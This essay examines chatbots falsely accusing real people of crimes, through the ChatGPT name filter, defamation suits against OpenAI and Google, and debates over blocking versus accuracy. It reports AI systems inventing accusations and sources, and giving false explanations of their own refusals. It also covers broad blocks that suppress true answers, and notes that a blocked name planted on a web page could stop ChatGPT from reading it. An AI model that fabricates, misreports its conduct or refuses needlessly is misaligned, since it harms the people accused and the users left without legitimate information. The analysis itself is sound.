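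Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, explains the method in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). Experts provoke the model into giving unsafe answers and supply safer ones, in the hope that the model will respond safely to a range of similar requests. Nobody specifies exactly what counts as similar, so the boundary depends on how the model generalizes from the experts' examples.

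A refusal can depend on who the target is, even when the request is otherwise the same. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia or the leader of China. The finding comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study covered requests for pamphlets, not questions about misconduct. Asking a model why it refused won't reveal the boundary either, since the Oversight Board found that models often give plausible, confident explanations that users shouldn't take as factual accounts of their behaviour.

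An easier method is a system instruction, which is text that the developer puts before every conversation. The developer might use it to tell the model not to discuss allegations against private individuals. A company can change the instruction in minutes, but the model still has to work out who is private and what an allegation is, and a user's framing can change how it responds, as happened when Bard was asked to act as a private investigator. Companies seldom publish these instructions. Zittrain thinks they should, because the instructions can contain moral and social judgments.

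A search engine can also leave out its written summary and show only links. This restricts the user the least, and it fits how search companies have treated summaries and links in the past. In 2004, as Zittrain recalls, an antisemitic site came first in a Google search for the word "Jew", and Google refused to change the results, saying its ranking was objective. Search companies have since begun to curate much more actively, but in the summary panels they write themselves, not in the links.

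But leaving out summaries removes good ones too, such as the later overview that included a warning not to confuse the Munich publisher with a dubious company. It also doesn't change the rest of the page. When Wolf River's executives typed the firm's name into the search box, Google's automatic suggestions also mentioned the nonexistent settlement.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It responded "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. People soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the practice back to 2023, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that much of the explanation was still speculation. The likely causes differ from name to name:

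- **Brian Hood**, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed the misconduct as a whistleblower. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and this was possibly the first block.
- **Jonathan Turley** had publicised the invented harassment story. He says that he never sued and that OpenAI never contacted him.
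- **Jonathan Zittrain** had not complained about anything. OpenAI told him that it had spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and added his because of whatever fabrications the checker saw.
- **Guido Scorza**, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his request that OpenAI stop using his personal information.
- **David Faber** is a presenter on the business channel CNBC. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why his name was on the list, though Techdirt guesses at a privacy request.
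- **David Mayer** was a mistake. OpenAI said that one of its tools had wrongly flagged the name, and it removed the block within days.

OpenAI's general account to Zittrain fits most of this. The company said the filter was a patch from early 2023 that covered a "tiny number" of names, and that it was used for privacy requests and for people about whom ChatGPT kept hallucinating. OpenAI did not apply the filter consistently. Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still write about Mark Walters, although he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

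The filter seems to have checked text after the model generated it. ChatGPT sometimes broke off halfway through Zittrain's name, but would write about him if it included his middle initial or called him "banana". When he asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, ChatGPT named two colleagues and left him out, so a filter meant to prevent false statements made an ordinary answer incomplete. The filter also didn't apply to the version of the model that OpenAI sells to other developers, whose products could presumably still repeat the original falsehoods.

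404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that a blocked name anywhere in a prompt ended the conversation, whatever the conversation was about. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. It also warns that someone could stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by adding a blocked name to it. A company with a bad record might post one in the comments under a critical article.

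The New York Times' *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes how a terror watch list had already caused problems for one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on the list had once used his name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted Mayer's travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to ChatGPT's block. When the newspaper asked ChatGPT, it replied "I'm not sure what happened there!" and added that it could normally mention any name.

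The block protected the people on the list from one harm but caused them another. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" in addition to the right to be forgotten. To suppress one invented story about him, OpenAI had also removed everything else, including his published work. It may have had no more precise tool at the time. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI told him it could filter his name only by blocking all information about him.

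The latest published test of these blocks appears to date from spring 2025, when MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT who Turley was and repeatedly got the same error message. Nobody seems to have published one in 2026, so it is unclear whether any of the original blocks are still in place.

Removal on request is still possible. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, as it stood in June 2026, explains that staff weigh each request individually. For allegations and convictions, they may consider how old the information is, whether it is accurate, whether it reflects the outcome of the proceedings, and whether it helps users judge somebody's professional conduct. No single factor is decisive, and OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts. Because staff judge individual cases rather than apply a rule about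 topics, the same conviction might stay in answers about a practising doctor but be removed from those about a retired shop assistant.

### Narrow or broad?

The first commenter's dilemma applies to any block. If it covers only one or two subjects, the model will still generate made-up accusations about all the others, which are probably the majority. If it covers every question whose answer might report wrongdoing, it removes much of history, law and journalism, along with the ordinary checks people make before handing over money. Rules in between don't avoid the problem. For example, the word rule blocks the acquittal but allows the question that led to the story about Holmen.

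A supporter of the ban could reply that an imperfect boundary is better than none. A harassment block might have spared Turley, and it would have left Holmen no worse off than he was. This is a good point. Blocking a class of questions is worthwhile if

$$f \cdot H > t \cdot L$$

Here $f$ is the share of questions in the class that would get a false accusation if they weren't blocked, and $H$ is the average harm of one. Likewise, $t$ is the share that would get a true and useful answer the asker won't find elsewhere, and $L$ is the average loss from not having it. Questions outside the class don't appear in the formula, so leaving other harms alone is not an objection to a narrow block.

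By this test, Palacios-González was probably right about the ChatGPT of early 2023. His lists mixed real cases with invented ones, and readers couldn't tell which names belonged there, so the lists were of little use as a warning. So $f$ was high and $t$ was low.

However, the same model also invented frauds, embezzlement and murders, and the same test would have justified blocking those. Each addition looks reasonable, but adding one subject after another leads to the broad block. That block may even be right for a program that can't look anything up, since nobody should have been using it to check on people. Once a system can retrieve documents, though, $f$ differs more between questions on the same subject than between subjects. A rule about murder has to treat Crippen and an unknown schoolteacher accused of the same crime alike, although $f$ should be tiny for Crippen and may be large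 for the schoolteacher.

Blocks that start as emergency measures also tend to stay. OpenAI's patch from early 2023 was still in place, largely unmodified, in December 2024, although the company planned something more refined. A reader commenting on the Techdirt post recalled that Google's photo software once labelled a Black couple as a gorilla. Google removed the label, and years later it had still not found a safe way to restore it.

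Volokh's post on The Volokh Conspiracy describes an imperfect boundary that does much better on this test. Suppose R.R. tells the company that he never pleaded guilty to anything. An employee confirms that the quotations don't exist and that there is no record of a prosecution. The company then adds the claim that he pleaded guilty to a table, and a filter checks every answer against the table before the user sees it. Volokh admits that the filter would sometimes block harmless mentions of R.R. and sometimes miss a reworded version of the lie. He argues that the law should require reasonable steps, not perfect ones, and that most people who look up R.R. want accurate information and won't try to get around the filter. Because the table contains only claims that someone has checked and found false, the filter would block very few true answers.

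A table of known falsehoods can protect people only after somebody complains. Turley found out about the accusation only because Volokh wrote to him. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT's answers stated that it knew of no reports against Turley up to September 2021, but it continued to generate false accusations against the philosophers on Palacios-González's lists. Most of those philosophers presumably didn't know about the accusations. A block on the whole subject would have protected them too.

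## False accusations and the pressure to stay silent

People seldom learn that a chatbot has falsely accused them, because usually only one user sees the answer, and that user has little reason to contact them. How far this justifies blocking a whole subject depends on how much harm the answers do and whether a milder measure, such as a warning to users, would prevent it.

### The harm in the known cases

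In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had reported from the courts for years, and Copilot had attributed the defendants' crimes to him. Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the article, thinks this happened because the words that most often appear with Bernklau's name come from his reports on abuse, violence and fraud. Thorne is inferring this, since Microsoft doesn't publish the training text.

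Microsoft then added an automatic response to questions about Bernklau that explains the error and clears him of the accusations. This seems fairer to him than blocking his name, but it may expose people to accusations they had never heard.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as the murderer of two of his sons, also discovered the falsehood by asking about himself. Neither man appears to have shown that anyone else received such an answer and acted on it, but both feared that someone would. Holmen had good reason to, because the answer also contained correct details about him, so a neighbour who read it would almost certainly have thought it was about him.

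ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian whistleblower, as a criminal. Hood was an elected mayor, so he depended on strangers' opinions of him. No court seems to have examined whether the false story harmed him.

The longest list of false answers concerns Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others give him a fictitious ex-wife, an assault conviction, and a guilty plea after supposedly shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up their sources. Google hasn't argued that any of the statements are true.

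There is less evidence about who read them. A woman asked Starbuck about the assault allegations, and another person told him they believed he had taken part in the riot. *Defamation in the AI Era*, an overview of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that his complaint says a mothers' group relied on the answers when deciding whether to support his business plans. Starbuck also alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objects that he wants the court to trust the AI about this number while arguing that it routinely makes things up about him. The objection seems right, because a language model doesn't normally have access to its conversations with other users.

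Starbuck also fears an attack on his family. The FBI is investigating death threats against him, but nobody has established that the AI answers prompted any of them.

The radio station CKOM reports that a Google AI Overview falsely listed the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as having convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled a concert he was due to play in December 2025. Stoddard (2026), in *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*, quotes the First Nation's later apology, in which it blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. He knows why he lost the concert only because the organisers had already booked him and had to give a reason. Organisers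 who were still choosing a performer could have passed him over without telling him.

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River Electric also found out from customers it had lost. The company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers then told them about the false story of a state lawsuit. According to Quinn Emanuel, the documented cancellations come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the company claims between $110 million and $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a letter that puts the company's losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, but some probably represents people who read the story and never called, whom the company cannot count.

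The clearest harms in these cases are a cancelled concert and some cancelled contracts. Palacios-González feared worse, including lost jobs and families, and gave the example of a human resources employee asking ChatGPT about an applicant. None of these cases involves a rejected job applicant, but employers seldom tell applicants why they turned them down, so we probably wouldn't hear about such rejections even if they were common.

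### The selector with 200 applicants

One reader under his post asked why a human resources department would ever be tempted to use AI for a background check. The next commenter, the one with the 200 applicants, in effect gave a reason that could apply even to people who aren't gullible.

Suppose a selector believes that the internet holds far more knowledge than they do, that ChatGPT can access much more of it than they can, and that ChatGPT is known to fabricate facts. They can validly conclude that an accusation from ChatGPT may rest on facts they don't know, or may be fabricated. The commenter thinks that passing over the accused applicant would often be rational, and in some cases perhaps not even unethical, because a scandal about the winner would be a major embarrassment and there are 199 other applicants.

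Some simple mathematics shows when this works. Let $p$ be the chance that an applicant whom the tool accuses has a real record of misconduct, and $q$ the same chance for an applicant whom it doesn't accuse. Let $D$ be the damage from choosing someone with a record, and $d$ the loss from taking the next-best applicant instead of the accused one. The selector gains by passing over the accused applicant if

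$$(p - q)\cdot D > d$$

In a pool of 200, the next-best applicant is often nearly as good, so $d$ is small. Even an improbable accusation can then be enough to reject an applicant, if it is more likely to be true of them than of somebody else.

Suppose that 1% of applicants have a real record and the tool finds 90% of them. In an average pool of 200, it correctly flags 1.8 of the 2 people with a record. If it also flags 2% of the 198 innocent applicants, or about 4 people, then only 1.8 of its 5.8 flags are correct, which is about 31%. If it flags only 0.1% of the innocent applicants, about 90% of its flags are correct. The table also includes a much worse tool for comparison.

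| Share of innocent applicants wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Passing over pays if $D$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 39.6 | 4% | $24d$ |
| 2% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 31% | $3.2d$ |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% | $1.1d$ |

At an error rate of 2%, most of the people the tool flags are innocent. The selector should still drop a flagged applicant if a scandal would be more than about three times as bad as settling for the runner-up. For a committee choosing between two excellent candidates for a prize, a scandal could easily be a hundred times as bad, and then the committee should drop flagged candidates even if the tool wrongly flags a fifth of innocent applicants. Dropping everyone the 2% tool flags reduces the chance that a randomly chosen remaining applicant has a record from 1% to about 0.1% and still leaves the selector 194 people to choose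 from, so nearly all of the harm falls on the four innocent people who were dropped.

A warning under the answer wouldn't help those four, because the selector in this example already knows exactly how unreliable the tool is. A warning could correct a selector who took the accusation as certain, but lowering their confidence from 100% to 31% doesn't change the decision.

The argument requires the accusations to carry some information. If a tool flags innocent people as often as guilty ones, $p$ equals $q$, and a selector who knows this has no reason to act on a flag. ChatGPT in early 2023 may have been almost that uninformative about little-known people. But few selectors would have known this, and Palacios-González's lists contained some real cases.

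A selector could also check the accusations. Looking into six people might take an afternoon, and treating them fairly seems worth that time, so the commenter may be too lenient about the ethics. But checking works much better for a supposed conviction than for supposed harassment in a private office, where finding nothing doesn't clear the applicant, so the selector might still prefer the runner-up.

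Applicants also face more than one selector. If each application has an independent 2% chance of being falsely flagged, someone who applies for 20 posts has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once. If the chance per application is 0.1%, that falls to 2%. If the tool instead repeats the same made-up accusation whenever anyone asks about a particular person, fewer people are harmed, but those who are may be rejected for all 20 posts.

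Unlike a warning, greater accuracy removes harm. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1% eliminates 19 out of 20 false accusations and keeps all the true ones. The remaining victims would find it harder to convince anyone of their innocence, because selectors would be right to trust the tool more. But most of them would have lost the job with the less accurate tool too, so total harm falls sharply. Blocking the subject eliminates all the false accusations, but also all the true ones. That was a reasonable trade for a tool that was mostly wrong, but it is a bad one if developers can achieve the lower error rate, for instance by having the tool answer only when it has found good evidence.

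### What a plaintiff must prove in the United States

Whether developers put money into accuracy or block the subject depends partly on what the errors cost them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and American defamation law makes it difficult to win a case against them. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about the plaintiff to a third party and was sufficiently at fault, and that the statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation. Henderson and colleagues point out that a falsehood you find by searching your own name doesn't count as defamation, because no third party has seen it. A claim based on the answers that Bernklau and Holmen found would fail this first requirement.

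The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must prove negligence (a lack of reasonable care) and actual harm. On purely private matters, a company could in principle be liable without fault, but Volokh notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that almost all states require negligence there too.

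These rules assume that somebody wrote the statement and had some belief about whether it was true. A language model has no intentions to examine, and the people who built it have usually never seen the sentence. They do know that the model will eventually defame somebody. Henderson and colleagues doubt that this general knowledge is enough, at least when a public figure sues, because courts have usually required awareness of a particular falsehood.

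Basing liability on what a company knew can reward companies for not checking their models for false accusations. If a company tests its model, finds that it falsely accuses people of crimes and trains it to stop, the company reduces the harm but also creates evidence that it knew about the problem. Henderson and colleagues therefore propose ignoring state of mind for AI output. They would hold a company liable only if it failed to follow standard practices for reducing false statements, and would give companies that follow them a safe harbour.

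It is also unclear how far Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies. The law protects online services from liability for content "provided by another information content provider", which is why Google isn't normally liable for falsehoods on the pages it links to. Volokh argues that it doesn't cover text written by a company's own program. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, applies the same reasoning to Starbuck's case. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled.

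Henderson and colleagues expect an AI search tool's legal immunity to depend on its technical design. A tool may keep its immunity if it only quotes web pages, but lose it if it writes its own sentences. A company could then be safer repeating a vicious rumour word for word than summarising it more carefully. Quoting doesn't protect people from accusations that a human made up, and the person accused would have to sue whoever first posted them.

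### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American judgment so far went against the plaintiff, Mark Walters, who hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. ABA Journal reports that after repeated requests, ChatGPT produced a false claim that Walters had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters had never worked there and had no part in the lawsuit.

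Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, separates her three grounds, any one of which would have been enough:

1. **Meaning.** Nobody in the journalist's position could reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also mentioned inaccurate output. The journalist had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and he had a copy of the real complaint.
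2. **Fault.** Walters could prove neither actual malice nor negligence. The court held that releasing software that can confabulate does not establish fault by itself, and it credited expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.
3. **Harm.** Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages, and the court found that he couldn't recover presumed or punitive damages either.

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains the rule behind the first ground. In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The rule makes sense for this journalist, who established within about ninety minutes that the story was untrue and had no further use for it. It works badly for the selector with 200 applicants, because the selector doesn't take the accusation as established fact either, yet the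 applicant still loses the job. Courts that treat a reader's doubts as a defence will miss this kind of harm.

Journalists, as well as chatbots, can make false reports about lawsuits. Nieman Lab's article about Bernklau mentions that Walters "successfully sued" OpenAI, but he lost the case eight months after the article appeared.

### The Delaware ruling in Starbuck's case

Starbuck's lawsuit differs from Walters's mainly in that he had complained for almost two years. In December 2023 he found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. Google combined Bard with its newer model Gemini that month.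 Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after these letters.

PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* puts the activist's claim at $15 million. Google asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that he had not properly alleged who received the statements, actual malice by Google, or damage to himself. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

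At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations and decides only whether he could possibly succeed, so the ruling is not a finding that Google defamed him. Google also assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that. Section 230 played no part in the decision.

It does limit how far other companies can rely on Walters. Adams notes that the Georgia court had evidence about which warnings the journalist saw, whereas nobody has yet established what Google showed to people who asked about Starbuck. She adds that in Delaware a plaintiff needn't prove that readers believed the statement, only that they would understand it as defamatory. Someone in Delaware who rejects an applicant over an accusation they only half believe could therefore still count as a reader. Adams also accepted Starbuck's fears for his family as harm, since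 emotional distress can be enough even under the law of Tennessee, where he lives.

His complaints to Google matter most for the question of fault. Refusing to correct a known error or making up sources can be evidence of actual malice. Google replied that he had not attached his letters or shown that they reached the engineers responsible. Adams left both points for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

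Adams also let through a much weaker allegation. Starbuck reports that Google's AI generated a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but was not prepared to disregard it before discovery. A language model generates a confession the same way it generates a criminal record, so this one should probably count for very little at trial.

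Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as being about Bard's statements, but the court's opinion uses them only as background evidence of what Google knew. There appears to be no later ruling.

### Notice-and-blocking

Starbuck's theory resembles the reasoning behind the table of known falsehoods that Volokh suggested for R.R. in 2023. Volokh calls this approach "notice-and-blocking" because the company blocks a specific falsehood once the victim reports it. It needs no new law, because a company that checks the complaint and still lets the falsehood appear has the knowledge that actual malice requires.

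Volokh compares the company to a reporter who is about to write that R.R. pleaded guilty to a federal crime. If R.R. says the story is false and the reporter publishes it without checking, the reporter shows reckless disregard for the truth. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court applied this standard to a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. The company can be liable even though no employee wrote the sentence, just as a bookshop can be liable once it knows that one of its books contains a libel. Volokh also doubts that a company whose program scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could convince a court that it can't check an answer for one man's name next to an embezzlement conviction.

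Blocking specific stories would help with only some of the accusations on Starbuck's list. If Google had blocked the story about the Capitol riot after it first appeared, the filter might have caught three repetitions. But most of the other accusations changed from one answer to the next, and no filter could have caught the one about the shooting before somebody reported it. A company that receives its tenth letter about the same person may decide to block the name instead.

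People can also send dishonest notices. Henderson and colleagues favour some form of notice system for persistent errors, but they warn that people have abused the similar system for copyright, and that someone could use an unsupported defamation claim to remove true information. Granting every claim costs a company less than checking each one, since a fraudster won't sue over a conviction that disappears from the answers.

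### The "first stab" argument

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for exempting AI companies from libel law altogether. On this view, an AI answer is only a first stab at the user's research. Someone who suspects a neighbour of beating his children should be able to tell the police without fear of a lawsuit, even if they are wrong, because investigating is the police's job. Likewise, AI users could gather as much tentative information as possible and check it before acting.

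Volokh takes this point seriously but thinks many users will stop at the first answer, especially when little is at stake for them. He imagines that a search for a doctor, Jane Schmane, routinely produces a fake quotation about a malpractice verdict. Prospective patients have plenty of other doctors to choose from, so they go elsewhere without checking. Each patient's decision is sensible, but together these decisions could ruin her practice. She is in the same position as the accused applicant, except that the people rejecting her never meet and each has even less reason to investigate.

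Volokh adds that the law protects mistaken reports to the authorities only where there are safeguards. Someone who deliberately lies may face punishment, a court can strike a false statement from the record, and the accused often gets a hearing. Schmane has none of these safeguards, since she doesn't know what her patients have read. Volokh also expects people to rely more on a first answer as the programs improve. He therefore opposes a general immunity where a reasonable alternative design could have avoided the harm.

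### Would liability make the tools too quiet?

Volokh also worries that the threat of liability will make AI companies withhold too much. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he notes that lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win, and that juries may find the best available design unreasonable because it let one libel through. OpenAI can pay for lawyers and insurance, but a small competitor might not enter the market. He predicts that companies will limit their systems' output, or at least output that names real people. Answers about politicians may become vaguer too, since a program can't reliably distinguish public officials from private citizens.

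Henderson and colleagues similarly predict that if nobody can know in advance what a model will generate about someone, the safe choices are a system that says only good things about people or one that says nothing about them. Either system would be poor for teaching history and might leave out the truth about a sexual predator.

A system limited to praise can also cause harm. Henderson and colleagues cite a California case, *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), in which a school administrator got a job after his former employers gave him falsely positive references. He sexually assaulted a student, and the court allowed her claim against the former employers. But courts seldom allow such claims. For example, one publisher escaped liability for a mushroom encyclopaedia that presented a deadly species as edible.

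A company has much more to fear from a false accusation than from failing to give a warning, because liability makes it pay for some of the harm from false accusations, while the person asking bears almost all of the loss when a true answer is missing. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore block too many answers if liability is heavy, and will have little reason to prevent false accusations if liability is very light.

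Henderson and colleagues include, among possible best practices, limits on what AI can say about especially sensitive subjects, much as the law limits how drug companies promote their products. But they also suggest labels, or using only quotations for those subjects, which would still give the user something to read. Combined with their safe harbour, these alternatives would let a company protect itself without refusing to answer.

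After the Munich judgment against Google, Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer tools would become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. This prediction seems plausible because the Munich case arose from such a confusion.

John Goldberg, a specialist in tort law who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. He agrees with most of Volokh's legal analysis but expects plaintiffs to have trouble proving the facts. An applicant who can prove that an employer rejected them over a falsehood an AI made up has a strong claim. Far more often, someone will hear from a friend that a certain question produces a libel about them, without knowing who else has asked it. They will struggle to prove that the libel caused any loss, and a prominent disclaimer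 may make the judge more sceptical.

Goldberg also expects politics to favour the companies. In his account, a slight risk of liability in 1995 was enough for the industry to get Section 230 from Congress, and a few expensive judgments about AI might bring a similar law. He thinks American courts and legislatures were hostile to immunity for most of the twentieth century but are now comfortable granting it for the sake of some greater good.

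The American cases so far mostly support him. Walters lost, and a court sent Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft to arbitration, which may never produce a public ruling. Wolf River spent months disputing whether its case belonged in state or federal court, until a judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had asked for the move too late. PPC Land counted at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation in about two years, which is very few for products that so many people use every week. Companies have so little at risk in court that fear of damages can't explain much of the silence in today's tools.

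But companies have responded to individual complaints and bad publicity. OpenAI blocked a few names, and Microsoft wrote a special answer about Bernklau. Meta, whose chatbot had also placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot, settled with him in August 2025 and gave him a role advising on political bias in its AI. Some of these responses removed true information as well as false, as Henderson and colleagues feared. They also did not help people who had no lawyer or audience, or who never learned of the accusation. Goldberg expects the courts to leave these same people without a remedy.

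## What true answers are for: choosing whom to trust and warning others

Refusing questions about wrongdoing spares people from invented accusations, but it also withholds true ones. The first commenter under Palacios-González's post argued that this can be dangerous too. Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to decide whom to work with, hire, fund or date.
2. What somebody has done in the past sometimes bears on that decision.
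3. The person deciding often can't learn it from the person concerned.
4. A search tool is where they look for it.
5. A tool that refuses can therefore leave them, or people who depend on them, exposed to a harm they would have avoided.

### Objections to the argument

Many people who look up somebody's past are only curious about a neighbour or a former classmate, and that person's privacy matters more than their curiosity. For some of the most sensitive decisions, such as who may teach children, many countries have official record checks with rules about accuracy and about who sees the result. A defender of the ban could say that people with a real need should use these checks, but people who are going on a first date or hiring a roofer often can't. A search tool also can't reliably tell a curious user from a worried one.

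People disagree more about whether past wrongdoing is still relevant. Someone who committed fraud at 25 may be honest at 50, but may never get the chance to show it if everyone can look up the fraud. Someone choosing among 200 applicants has little reason to be fair about a conviction, whether it is invented or true but irrelevant. Accurate answers can therefore cause undeserved harm, and a society that wants offenders to find work has a reason to make some of those answers hard to get.

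When someone is asked directly about their past, a reassuring reply is weak evidence, because the people who pose the greatest risk also have the most reason to lie. Asking may still seem fairer than searching, since it gives the person a chance to explain. Employers try to avoid relying on the person's word by asking for references, but references can fail too.

Even if we grant all this, refusing to help someone may not count as harming them. By Palacios-González's definition, a tool that refuses seems to do no harm, because it leaves the asker where they would be if the tool didn't exist. This argument is less convincing once people rely on such tools and have given up other ways of checking. A company choosing between two designs should still count the losses under each, whether or not it calls them harms.

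### The references for Robert Gadams

The California case of Randi W. shows how large those losses can be. Henderson and colleagues cite it as a warning about systems that only praise people. The court ruled before any trial, so it had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true.

Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.*, Chin (1997) describes how Robert Gadams worked for three school districts between 1985 and about 1991. Officials in the first allegedly knew that he had given female pupils back massages and made sexual remarks to them. He left the second under pressure after parents complained of sexual overtures to students. The third forced him to resign over allegations that included sexual touching.

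Officials in all three districts nevertheless wrote him glowing references, on forms that said the information would go to prospective employers. One wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend Mr. Gadams for any position!" A fourth district hired him as vice principal of a middle school. In February 1992 he allegedly molested Randi W., a 13-year-old student, in his office.

The district was choosing whom to trust, but most of the harm fell on a child who had no part in the choice. This is why the fifth step of the argument mentions people who depend on the asker. When a parent checks a babysitter or a charity checks a volunteer, a missed warning may harm those people much more than it harms the asker.

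The former employers pointed out that their letters neither mentioned nor denied any complaints. They argued that no reasonable person expects a reference to give the whole truth. Chin replied that once they chose to describe Gadams's character, they had to disclose the facts that "materially qualify" the description. Unreserved praise strongly implied that he was safe around female students. The court held that the writer of a reference owes third parties a duty not to misrepresent a former employee if doing so would create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury.

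But the court did not require anyone to write a warning. Chin notes that the officials could have avoided liability by disclosing everything relevant or by sending a "no comment" letter that confirmed little more than the dates of employment. The court also rejected a claim based on the officials' failure to report Gadams to the authorities, because the reporting law did not protect students outside their own districts.

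A search tool that declines to answer resembles an employer who sends the "no comment" letter, so the case gives no legal support to the claim that refusal is wrong. The officials also allegedly knew about the complaints from their own work, while a search tool can find only what somebody has published. If the complaints about Gadams never left the districts' files, even an unrestricted tool would not have found them.

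The analogy works better for a tool that answers selectively. If a headteacher asks for a summary of an applicant's career, and a filter removes every allegation but leaves the awards and praise, the summary misleads in the same way the letters did. A company that wants to restrict this subject should therefore decline such a request openly, or at least say that it has left something out.

Widespread silence also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The districts warned that liability would lead employers to stop writing references, and Chin quotes a legal scholar who observed that many had already adopted "no comment" policies, which hurt both employers and applicants. An excellent teacher gains nothing from a former employer who won't comment on anyone, and a childminder can't benefit from a clean record if parents' search tools refuse to check it.

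### Two businessmen who wanted Google to forget

European courts have considered the objection about rehabilitation in cases about ordinary search engines. In Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results of a search for their name. Lawyers call this delisting. The pages stay online, and other search terms can still lead to them.

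Warby (2018), in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*, decided two such claims at the High Court in London, rejecting one and upholding the other although the cases looked alike. Both claimants were businessmen with old convictions that were "spent", meaning enough time had passed for English law to treat them, for most purposes, as if they had never happened. The judge withheld the men's names so that the case wouldn't publicise what they wanted to hide.

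| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy involving serious dishonesty, in a property business that dealt with the public | Conspiracy to tap phones and hack computers, to find out who was behind threats and damage |
| Date of conviction | Late 1990s | More than ten years before the judgment |
| Attitude | Contested the charge and still didn't accept his guilt | Pleaded guilty and showed genuine remorse |
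| Sentence | Four years, spent only because Parliament changed the rules | Six months, always due to become spent |
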